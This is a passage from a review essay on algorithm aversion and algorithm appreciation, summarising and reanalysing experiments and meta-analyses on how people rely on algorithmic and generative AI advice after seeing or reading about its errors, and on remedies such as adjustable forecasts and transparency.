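Study 4 comes closest to an even comparison because participants judged the model against a stranger instead of themselves. Average confidence in the stranger was 3.11 among people who had seen neither forecaster perform and 2.79 among those who had seen only the stranger. Confidence in the model was likewise lower among those who had seen only the model, at 2.86 compared with 3.30. Both differences were significant, and the model's was only slightly larger, even though its errors were smaller. Testing whether people punish an algorithm more than a person for the same error would require holding the error constant.

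### The same error from a person and from an algorithm

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, studied responses to bad advice using forecasts for managing hospital operations. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021) describe the design in *To err is human, not algorithmic*. Participants made 14 forecasts, such as the average length of a surgical operation, from charts and data, and their pay depended on their accuracy. Each had a computer or human adviser. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone's advice was far from the right answer.

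After the bad advice, people reduced their use of the computer's advice significantly more than their use of the person's. Both advisers had the same record up to that point and made the same error, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain the result. The experiment also measured how much people used the advice, which avoids the problem of the all-or-nothing bet. Prahl and Van Swol did not replicate the earlier finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. As in the 2015 studies, the computer's disadvantage appeared after an error.

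Participants had only six pieces of advice to judge by, so some fall was reasonable for both advisers. A larger fall for the computer would also be reasonable if they had grounds to think that a computer's error would recur and a person's would not. The experiment shows that people treat the same error differently depending on which adviser makes it. Whether they are wrong to do so depends on what they could sensibly believe about each adviser.

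Renier and colleagues looked at reactions other than reliance. They analysed responses from 709 people who had read about John, a fictional applicant whom either a person or an algorithm wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage. Readers were less accepting of the algorithm's error than of the person's, felt more negative about it and were keener to see somebody act on it. They also forgave the algorithm less, but they blamed it less and held it less accountable.

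These reactions stayed much the same whether the consequences for John were mild or severe, and they didn't depend on whether the scenario described the algorithm as better than humans or only as good. This is a little discouraging for someone deciding whether to publish an accuracy record, because it suggests that telling people an algorithm generally outperforms humans does not soften their response to a particular mistake. However, an assurance in a story is much weaker evidence than an accuracy record, and nobody in this study had to decide whether to follow the algorithm again. The questions about what should happen next were also not quite equivalent. The harshest option for the algorithm was to stop using it, while for the person it was dismissal, which many people would hesitate to recommend after one error.

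By contrast, *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) predicted that consumers would respond less negatively to a brand after a harmful error by an algorithm than after one by a person. *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), the American Marketing Association's summary of the findings, reports that people were more forgiving when an algorithm failed. This fits the finding of Renier and colleagues that people blame an algorithm less. However, a customer can be lenient with a company because a computer made the error and still not want that computer to handle her own application. Experiments on blame therefore cannot establish how errors affect reliance.

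Seeing an algorithm err has not always put people off. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system, a program built from specialists' rules, after seeing it err. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people in a preregistered online experiment to evaluate answers to economic questions, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had produced each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. The experiment did not test how people react after watching an algorithm fail, but its result is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, which the 2015 studies did not find either.

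Among these later studies, only Prahl and Van Swol's compared how much people reduced their use of advice after a human and an algorithm made the same error. It supports the claim that people cut back more on the algorithm's advice, but the evidence is limited to one piece of bad advice in one kind of task.

### Errors by generative AI on easy and hard tasks

The model in the 2015 studies made one kind of forecast. A generative AI system, which produces text, images or other material on request, can do many kinds of tasks. It may fail at something people find easy after succeeding at something they find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. A mistake on an easy task might alarm users more than one on a hard task, because it suggests that they cannot predict where the system will fail.

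Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched ten attempts. For each, they saw a sketch of the intended diagram and the instructions, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary that included the error percentage, so they had both the individual cases and an overall figure.

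Next they bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. Someone who doesn't mind risk and expects the tool to succeed half the time should bid $0.25.

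More errors led to lower bids. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Risk-neutral participants who expected the tool to succeed at the same rate as in the ten attempts would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Their bids would have fallen by $0.20 between one error and five, whereas the actual average fell by only $0.06.

So these participants did not overreact to each additional error. They bid like someone who had already seen about 23 attempts, 9 of them successful, and added the ten new attempts to that experience. Many had presumably used AI tools before, and they had to write their own instructions in the bidding stage, so they had reasons to expect less success than the demonstration suggested. Whether a bid of $0.27 after a single error was too low depends on how often the tool would have succeeded with their own instructions.

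People bid about the same whether they had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams ($0.23 on average) or complex ones ($0.25), and the difference was not significant (p = .161). Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger difference, partly because two earlier studies found that people judge a system less accurate when it errs on an easy task. Their own participants' general expectations of AI did fall slightly more after errors on easy tasks.

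An exploratory analysis found an exception among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. In this group, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on complex ones. People who follow AI more closely may already expect it to fail in odd places. However, the researchers found the difference by searching through many subgroups, so it needs a new test.

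Every participant saw the tool fail at least once, so the experiment has no equivalent of the people in 2015 who chose without seeing any forecasts. It also has no equivalent of the human adviser in Prahl and Van Swol's study, because the alternative to using the tool was to keep the money. The experiment shows that people's bids for a generative AI tool fall as its errors increase, but not whether bids for a human illustrator who got the same diagrams wrong would have fallen less.

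## Why an algorithm's errors cost it more trust, and what restores it

In Prahl and Van Swol's hospital experiment, people reduced their use of a computer's advice more than their use of a person's after both made the same mistake. Researchers have offered five main explanations: people may expect machines to be nearly perfect, believe that machines can't learn, care mostly about answers that are exactly right, overrate their own judgment, or want some control over the result. Each explanation suggests a remedy, and experimenters have often judged these remedies by whether people used the algorithm more. That is a weak test, because a remedy that only makes algorithms more attractive would also increase the use of a bad one.

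### Expecting a machine to be near perfect

If people assume that computers hardly ever err, an algorithm's first mistake contradicts that assumption, while they learn little from a person's mistake because they already expect people to err. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) calls this a common explanation for why people turn away from algorithms they have seen err. The beliefs recorded in the 2015 experiments support a milder version. Participants who hadn't seen the airline model perform expected five times as many exact hits as it achieved, though still well short of perfection.

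Warning people about an algorithm's errors may not be enough to make them choose it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them in advance that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants then had to commit to either the model's forecasts or their own before seeing any of the model's. In a laboratory study, 32% chose the model, and in an online study, 47% did. In 2015, about two-thirds of the people who had seen no errors chose a similar model.

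The warning may not have caused the lower figures, because the tasks differed and neither of the 2016 studies had a group without the warning. Still, these participants had not seen the model make errors, so if anything surprised them, it was the published figure.

Einhorn, whose 1986 work Dietvorst and colleagues cite, proposed nearly the opposite explanation: people assume that algorithms err but believe that humans can be perfect. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants replace their own forecasts with an algorithm's and others with an earlier participant's. The researchers gave both advisers the same average error of 17.5 percentiles. When participants couldn't alter the forecasts, 46% accepted the algorithm's and 21% accepted the person's. People who had only read about the errors therefore didn't hold them against the algorithm in particular,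 although the human adviser was not an expert.

People may also compare an algorithm with the wrong standard. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. They stuck with human forecasts even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask which is better. Correcting people's expectations of the algorithm would not correct this mistake.

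### Believing that algorithms can't learn

Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments thought algorithms were better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. They thought people were better at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and detecting exceptions to the rule. People who believe this have a reason to react more strongly to an algorithm's error than to a person's, because they expect the algorithm to repeat it.

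Berger and colleagues tested whether people would forgive an algorithm's errors if they saw it improve. Their 452 online participants played the manager of a call centre and estimated a day's calls from six facts, such as the day of the week and recent sales. After eight practice days, they made one estimate for a bonus, saw an adviser's estimate and revised their own. The adviser was described as either an "industry expert" or "prediction software".

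Some participants saw nothing from the adviser until this final estimate. The others saw its forecast and the true number on every practice day. In this second group, some participants saw an adviser whose error stayed between about 4.5% and 6.3% with no clear trend, and the rest saw one whose error fell steadily from 12% to 4.5%.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Weight on the software's advice | Weight on the expert's advice |
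| --- | --- | --- |
| No forecasts | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Eight forecasts without a trend | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Eight forecasts that improved | 63.6% | 54.9% |

Seeing the software err without improving nearly halved the weight people gave it, and seeing it improve reversed most of that drop. Both differences were statistically significant. In the middle row, people gave the software less weight than the expert, but this difference was only marginally significant (p < .1). Seeing the expert improve did not increase the weight people gave the expert, perhaps because they already assume that a person will learn.

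Berger and colleagues report how far people followed the advice, but not whether their final estimates became more accurate. Their design allows a rough check, because they gave the advisers about the same average error as people had made in a pretest, 5.5%. The best weight on the advice was therefore about 50%. By that standard, people who had never seen the software perform gave it too much weight, although they couldn't have known that, and people who saw it err without improving gave it slightly too little.

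It made sense to give the improving software more than 50% of the weight if participants expected it to stay at its latest level. With independent errors of 4.5% for the software and 5.5% for the person, the best weight for the software is about 60%, close to the 63.6% that participants gave it. So they may have read the trend correctly. However, the group averages are imprecise. For example, the 24-point gap between expert and software in the middle row has a standard error of 13 points.

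A published record that gives only an average would hide such a trend. In this experiment it would even have favoured the wrong adviser, because the improving adviser had the larger average error over the eight days (6.3% against 5.5%). A list of dated forecasts would show the improvement.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) also showed people an algorithm improving, to counter the belief that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) proposes a simpler method, an explicit "learning" label. According to its subtitle, people are willing to use algorithms that carry one. But a supplier can put the label on a system that has stopped improving, so users who see only the label have to take the improvement on trust. Evidence that the errors have become smaller gives them a reason to rely on the system more.

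### Caring mostly about exact hits

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels much larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12.

This can make a less accurate forecaster more attractive. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 10 otherwise. The average error is 4 for the algorithm and 5 for the person. Now suppose that the penalty a user feels is the square root of the error:

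- The algorithm's penalty is √4 = 2 every time.
- The person's penalty is 0 half the time and √10 ≈ 3.16 the other half, which averages 1.58.

The user prefers the person. More generally, suppose the felt penalty is the error raised to a power α. When α = 1, the penalty equals the error and the user prefers the algorithm. The user prefers the person whenever α is below about 0.76, so the curve doesn't have to bend as sharply as a square root (α = 0.5).

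A user with this preference may still correctly judge who is more accurate. The preference helps her if only near-perfect forecasts are rewarded, but harms her when the size of an error matters, as it does for a manager who has to pay for unsold stock.

In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people chose between forecasting methods based on how likely each seemed to produce a near-perfect answer. When average performance was equal, people preferred the method whose results varied more. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which the researchers made the outcome harder to predict. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as uncertainty rose. Participants became more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better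 on average.

Dietvorst (2025) followed this up with 16 studies in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*. In one, participants imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated how happy they would be with each possible error. Being off by one petal instead of exactly right lowered their rating by 2.30 points on a nine-point scale, while no additional petal of error lowered it by more than 0.95 points.

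Some of the choice experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. In one, 87% of 502 participants chose a model that was exactly right in six of nine practice cases over a model built to avoid large misses, although the bonus rule favoured the second. Based on the stimuli and the rule, the expected bonus was about $1.01 with the first model and $1.07 with the second, so the choice cost people roughly 6 cents. But the first model also had the smaller average absolute error (2.3 against 3.2), so someone who weighted every unit of error equally would have preferred it too.

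Another of Dietvorst's experiments avoids this problem. Participants watched a "number machine" turn three inputs into an output. In each of 20 practice rounds, they predicted the output, then saw a model's prediction and the right answer. For half of the participants, the model was always off by 1. For the other half, it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the rest. Both versions had the same average error and earned the same expected bonus, but 36% of the first group chose the model over their own predictions, compared with 51% of the second.

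The additional people who chose the variable model made better decisions by doing so. In the paid round, participants' own predictions missed by 1.67 on average, while the models missed by 0.96, so each person who switched to either model could expect smaller errors. However, a developer may not always be able to offer exact hits without lowering average accuracy, and then greater use could come with worse forecasts.

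People will accept only so much error to get a few perfect predictions. Dietvorst also had participants choose between a model that was exactly right in two of ten cases but off by 4 or 8 in the others, and a model that was always off by 1, and 92% chose the second.

### Overrating one's own judgment

People who overestimate their own forecasting ability will reject an algorithm they ought to use, even if they don't particularly distrust machines. The experiment that gave the same stated error for the algorithm and the earlier participant suggests how much this overconfidence matters. Among people who couldn't adjust the forecasts, 54% chose their own over the algorithm's, and 79% chose their own over the other person's.

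Showing people how accurate their own forecasts were has had mixed results in restoring trust in algorithms. In the 2015 airline task, people who had seen both their own results and the model's estimated their own average error almost perfectly, but most still bet on their own forecasts. In Dietvorst's number-machine experiment, participants saw the right answer after each of 20 predictions, and only 11 of 501 did better than the model. Nearly two-thirds of those with the steady model still chose their own predictions.

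Some of them may have wanted a chance of being exactly right, which the steady model never gave them. But that explains less about the people who saw the variable model, since nearly half of them refused it even though it was exactly right half the time. They either expected to improve or had some other reason to make the decision themselves.

More practice might reduce algorithm aversion. In the working paper *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had participants forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with a forecasting computer available. They argue that overconfidence and algorithm aversion are closely related, and that money at stake, repeated feedback and growing experience can teach people to assess themselves better. An admissions officer may wait a year or more for feedback on an applicant she admitted,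 and she never learns how the applicants she turned down would have done.

### Wanting some control

The 2016 experiments mainly tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts a little. In the laboratory study of 288 people, one group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model, and another could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. In those groups, 76% and 73% chose the model, compared with 32% in the group that could not change the forecasts.

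The online study, with 816 participants, varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. The model was chosen by 71% of those who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those who could adjust by up to 5 and 68% of those who could adjust by up to 2. The average changes were smaller than the limits allowed, at 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles respectively. People seem to have wanted some say in the forecast without caring much how large it was.

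In both studies, people who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately and earned more than people who couldn't, because fewer of them relied on their own forecasts alone. But people who couldn't adjust the model had to use either its forecasts or their own, and most made the worse choice. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the adjustments themselves improved the model's forecasts.

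In a third study, researchers assigned each of 818 participants to one of three conditions for the first round of ten forecasts: using the model's forecasts unchanged, adjusting them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjusting them freely. People who adjusted freely made significantly larger errors than the model alone, but people limited to 10 percentiles did not.

Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts. More than 80% in every group still used the model in some form, so this remedy survived the news that the forecasts had missed. The average errors in the second round were:

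| Method chosen for the second round | Average absolute error, in percentiles |
| --- | --- |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

The first two figures do not differ significantly, so limited adjustment did not measurably increase error. Free adjustment added about 2 percentiles to the model's error, and not using the model added about 6. By these figures, allowing free adjustment improves average accuracy if at least a third of the people who choose it would otherwise have refused the model. People chose their own methods in this round, so part of the difference may reflect differences between the people who chose each method. But the researchers randomly assigned which adjustment option people were offered, and those offered limited adjustment also did better than those offered free adjustment.

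Adjusting the model may also have changed what people thought of it. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust it chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had used it unchanged in the first round. But the second group had made no forecasts of their own then, so they had no evidence of how badly they might do.

Letting people adjust a forecast raised their acceptance of it by about the same amount whether it came from an algorithm or another person, so control doesn't repair a distrust specific to machines. In the experiment with two advisers, permission to adjust by 5 percentiles raised acceptance of the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and of the other person's from 21% to 41%.

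*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* replicated the finding that letting people make small changes to an algorithm's results reduces their aversion to it, but found that giving them a say in its design reduced aversion less.

A tight limit on adjustments works well only if the user has little to add. The applicant who took his entrance test with a fever needed a correction of 30 percentiles, and a 10-percentile limit would have let the admissions officer make only a third of it. She would do better with a rule that allows large changes when she can name a relevant fact the system didn't have.

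### Showing how the model works

Another possible remedy is to show people how the model works, on the theory that they reject what they can't understand. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues tested this alongside adjustability in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). Their 280 participants forecast hourly bicycle rentals from six facts about the time and the weather. The model added up a separate contribution from each fact, so six small charts could show its whole logic. About half the participants saw the charts, and everyone learned that the model's forecasts were off by 80 bicycles on average.

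Letting people adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. The charts made little difference. Of the people who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. Only 180 people made that choice, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18, and a useful effect remains possible.

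The average errors, in bicycles, were:

| What participants could do | With charts | Without charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept or reject the model | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Adjust it by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Adjust it freely | 96.6 | 102.7 |

People who saw the charts did somewhat better in every row, but the overall difference was not significant (p = .09). Letting people adjust the model's predictions clearly helped. Yet even the best group's average error was about a fifth larger than the 80 they would have had by leaving the predictions unchanged. Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, so some adjustments reduced the error. Bohlen and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Sele and Chugunova. According to its title, keeping a human in the loop increases uptake of automated decisions but reduces accuracy.

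The charts described the model in general, and participants saw them only once, before the forecasts began. Participants couldn't use them to judge whether the model was likely to be wrong about a particular wet Tuesday, which they needed to know to adjust its forecast well.

### The remedies taken together

In *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The overall effect was 0.23. If that figure is in standard deviations, as such effect sizes usually are, the average person who received an intervention was more willing to use the algorithm than about 59% of those who didn't. Interventions that changed the setting in which people use the algorithm, rather than the person or the algorithm, had the largest effect, 0.55, which would raise the 59% to about 71%.

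Reducing aversion improves decisions only when people use the algorithm less than they should. The interventions that Capogrosso and colleagues consider promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither of these depends on how often the algorithm is right, so either might persuade people to follow an inaccurate algorithm just as well as an accurate one.

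### Reading about errors and living through them

An admissions officer who reads her system's record will prefer exact hits, since Dietvorst's participants had that preference even when they only imagined errors. A page that listed how often the system came within 5 percentiles would suit that preference better than one that gave only the average error.

Reading a system's published accuracy record can also change a user's expectations, although it may put her off before she has tried the system. She can learn from the record that the system is improving only if the entries have dates.

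A record that covers only the system won't correct her opinion of her own judgment. No record can give her control over the forecasts, because the university decides whether she may adjust them. The 2016 participants wanted that control after reading a single average, so people can want it without having watched an algorithm fail.

The effect of experiencing an adviser's errors firsthand is less clear. In the experiments by Berger and colleagues and by Prahl and Van Swol, people made their own forecasts while they watched the adviser err. Neither experiment had a group that only read a list of the same errors, so the drop in reliance could be smaller or larger for people who only read about them.

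## Algorithm appreciation when no errors are shown

If the university publishes no accuracy record, the admissions officer may know little about her adviser except that it is an algorithm. Logg and colleagues tested how people respond to that fact alone. They gave everyone in an experiment the same advice, varied only whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from people, and revealed nothing about past errors. People gave more weight to the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, an effect the researchers call algorithm appreciation.

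### The same advice under two labels

In Experiment 1A, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study and one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that the advice was the average estimate of past participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

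People moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d). People's confidence in their estimates rose by about 9 points on a 100-point scale after the algorithm's advice, compared with 4 after advice from other people. Participants who were better with numbers gave the algorithm's advice more weight, but age made no difference.

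Two further experiments tested judgments about matters of taste. In one, participants saw a graph of a song's past positions in the Billboard Hot 100 and forecast its position that week. In the other, they read about a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable Julia or Mike would find that person. The advice was again an average of earlier participants' answers.

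| Experiment | Participants | Weight on the algorithm's advice | Weight on people's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A, a stranger's weight | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| 1B, song rankings | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| 1C, romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% |
| 2, a stranger's weight, with advice from a single participant or an algorithm | 102 | 50% | 35% |

Researchers in the field expected the opposite. Logg and colleagues showed 119 of them the materials from the matchmaking experiment and asked them to predict the results. More accurate predictions gave them a better chance of winning a $100 bonus. On average, they predicted that participants would give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given the algorithm's advice about 12 points more. Senior researchers did no better than graduate students.

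One reason for the mistake may be how researchers cite the 2015 experiments. Logg and colleagues quote later papers that treat those experiments as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, although the participants who had seen no errors mostly preferred the model.

### Whether 45% was enough

Algorithm appreciation is the difference between the weight people give to advice from an algorithm and the weight they give to advice from other people. In Experiment 1A, both weights were far too low. If 415 people's guesses err independently around the truth, the error variance of their average is 1/415 of one person's, so the best weight on that average is over 99%. Suppose a participant first guessed 184 pounds, which was 20 pounds too high. She would end up about 14 pounds too high if she gave the advice a weight of 30%, about 11 pounds too high if she gave it 45%, and off by one pound if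 she adopted it completely.

The participants couldn't check the advice, but those who read that it came from people knew it was an average, which was a good reason to give it much more than 30% weight. Others gave the algorithm 45%, close to the 48% that Bailey and colleagues found for advisers whose description suggests good advice. That is a normal weight for a good adviser, but the advice here deserved more.

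Logg and colleagues measured the shortfall directly in a further experiment with 671 people, who also made a visual estimate. Some received advice from one person chosen at random from 314, and others from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. This time the algorithm's advice was actually better. The best weight to give the advice was about 50% for the single person and, by the researchers' reckoning, 100% for the algorithm.

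| Source of the advice | Weight people gave it | Best weight | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 24% | 50% | 26 points |
| Algorithm based on 314 people | 34% | 100% | 66 points |

These participants showed algorithm appreciation, yet they under-relied on the algorithm by much more than on the person. A weight of only 34% on a calculation from 314 people's estimates is hard to justify when 50% is right for a single stranger's estimate. The 100% benchmark is a little strict, though, because the description did not explain that the algorithm averaged the estimates, so people could reasonably have given it less than full weight.

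The same preference can also produce over-reliance, because people cannot tell from a label whether the advice is accurate. If the advice in the photograph experiment had been 60 pounds too high, the participants who weighted it at 45% would usually have done worse than those who weighted it at 30%.

### When the alternative is one's own judgment

An admissions officer usually has to weigh the system's estimate against her own judgment. In Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues used the airline-ranking task from the 2015 experiments and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus, without showing them any past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate.

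Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale. The difference between the groups came from their confidence in the human estimates, which was 2.86 for people's own estimates and 2.53 for another participant's.

### Professionals who discounted everyone

Experiment 4 compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on the events came from a forecasting tournament. Some participants read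 that it was the forecasters' average, and others read that it was an algorithm's estimate.

The public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the forecasters'. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30% that people typically give to advice. They therefore resisted advice in general, and it made little difference to them whether the advice was labeled as the algorithm's or the forecasters'.

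Logg and colleagues conclude that this made the professionals less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on "yes" and "no" and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a wrong one made with complete confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate after advice from people, but the public was significantly more accurate than the professionals after advice from the algorithm.

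That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on three events and the advice was poor on one of them. The advice put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12%, and the US imposed them two days before the deadline. Anyone who started above 12% became less accurate by moving towards it. The advice had Brier scores of 0.08 on Tesla, 1.55 on the sanctions and 0.42 on Brexit. Its average was 0.68, whereas a forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.50. The tournament forecasters may still have deserved more trust than the professionals gave them, since good forecasters sometimes miss, but three events are too few to show how much. The photograph is a clearer case, because the professionals largely ignored nearly perfect advice on a task in which they had no expertise.

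### Why the experiments disagree

The research on aversion and the research on appreciation differ in at least five ways. For the two best-known papers, they are:

| Feature of the design | The 2015 experiments on aversion | Logg and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | Some groups saw the model's errors | Nobody saw any |
| Human alternative | Oneself, or a stranger in one study | Other people, or oneself in one condition |
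| Response | A single choice of forecaster | Mostly a revised estimate |
| Expertise of the human | No special expertise | Mostly ordinary participants |
| Task | Student results and airline rankings | Similar tasks, plus songs and attraction |

These papers are nearly alike on the factors in the last two rows, so those factors can't explain why the results differ. They do help explain results in the wider literature, where the human is often a doctor or another expert and the task is often personal.

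Whether participants had seen errors best explains why the two papers' results differ, because most people in both preferred the algorithm before seeing any. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) found signs of both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion in one experiment. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph and then saw advice, either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the third of the paper's three experiments, half the advice was correct and half was double the true number.

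People gave the bad advice less weight than the good advice, whether it was labelled as coming from the crowd or the algorithm. The reduction was 11 percentage points for the crowd and more than 14 for the algorithm, so people penalised the algorithm more for the same error. But the regression estimates also suggest that people gave the algorithm's bad advice more weight than the crowd's. This can happen if they gave the algorithm's good advice enough extra weight to outweigh the larger penalty.

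The extra penalty was small, about 3.5 points, and only just significant (p = .043). Participants also had to notice for themselves that a number looked wrong, rather than read a record of confirmed errors. They seem to have noticed only with easy pictures. On hard ones, the estimates imply that they gave good and bad advice about the same weight.

In all three experiments, the algorithm's advantage over the crowd was also nearly 4 points larger for hard pictures than for easy ones. In the second experiment, where every participant received advice from both sources, the algorithm had no clear advantage on easy pictures. Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies had found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite one, so the effect may depend on the task.

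In Experiment 3 by Logg and colleagues, the share of people who chose the algorithm was 22 percentage points lower when the alternative was their own judgment than when it was another person's. This difference cannot explain algorithm aversion by itself, because a majority still chose the algorithm over themselves. In the 2015 experiments, even when the alternative was a stranger's judgment, people chose the algorithm less often after seeing it make errors.

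Logg and colleagues tested whether having to choose between advisers would turn appreciation into aversion. In Experiment 2, one group of 52 people learned about both advisers and chose which to hear from, and 39 chose the algorithm. Both were outside advisers, though, so nobody had to give up their own estimate.

In *Who Is the Expert?* (Hou and Jung, 2021), people favoured whichever source seemed more competent. Changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm produced appreciation in one experiment and aversion in another. In Promberger and Baron (2006), participants imagined themselves as patients and followed a doctor's recommendation about an operation more often than a computer's. Logg and colleagues point out that such a result is hard to call a bias, because nobody has established how much weight a single doctor deserves. A patient who knows nothing about the computer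 may be right to prefer the doctor.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and that presenting a task as more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it. Logg and colleagues cite similar findings that people relied on friends over a recommendation algorithm for books, films and jokes. In their own matchmaking experiment, which looks like an exception, participants were predicting another person's taste (Julia's or Mike's), which is a question of fact. People choosing a film for themselves may feel that no outsider knows the answer better than they do.

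### What the pooled studies found

Several teams have since pooled experiments comparing responses to AI and to humans. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), the studies covered 93 decision contexts, such as cancer diagnosis. Coders rated each context on both conditions.

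People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans elsewhere (d = −0.50). If responses are normally distributed, the average response to AI was more favourable than about 61% of responses to humans where both conditions held, and about 31% elsewhere. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasts as an example that meets both conditions. Skin cancer diagnosis does not, because people want a doctor to treat them as individuals even if AI is at least as accurate.

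A supplementary analysis, which split the contexts at the median rating, shows how far capability alone goes:

| How coders rated the context | Preference for AI over humans (d) |
| --- | --- |
| AI capable, little need for personal treatment | 0.20 |
| AI capable, more need for personal treatment | −0.36 |
| AI less capable, more need for personal treatment | −0.40 |
| AI less capable, little need for personal treatment | −0.70 |

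An accuracy record could change how capable an adviser seems but not how personal a task is. By these figures, a good record might turn aversion into appreciation for sales forecasts but achieve much less for medical advice. The data do not test this, because the coders rated contexts and nobody gave participants a record to change their minds. Results also varied widely within each row. The 80% prediction interval for the top row, the range in which a new result should fall four times in five, runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so some contexts that meet both conditions will still show aversion.

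The admissions officer might accept her system or resist it. According to MIT Sloan's article, a recruiter may see ranking applicants as impersonal work that AI does well, while the applicants feel it is very personal. The officer might accept her system for the recruiter's reason and still face complaints from applicants.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a mild average aversion (d = −0.21). The effects varied widely. The 95% prediction interval in the team's published analysis output, *Descriptive Statistics*, runs from −1.20 to 0.78, so a new experiment could find strong aversion or strong appreciation without contradicting the average.

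Part of the variation depends on whether the human in the comparison was an expert. The effect size d was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01, which indicates no preference, when the human was not. Because 355 of the 440 effects used experts, the average mostly describes AI against experts, whereas participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with people like themselves. The objectivity of the task mattered less than Castelo's experiments might suggest. The effect size was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, and the difference was not significant.

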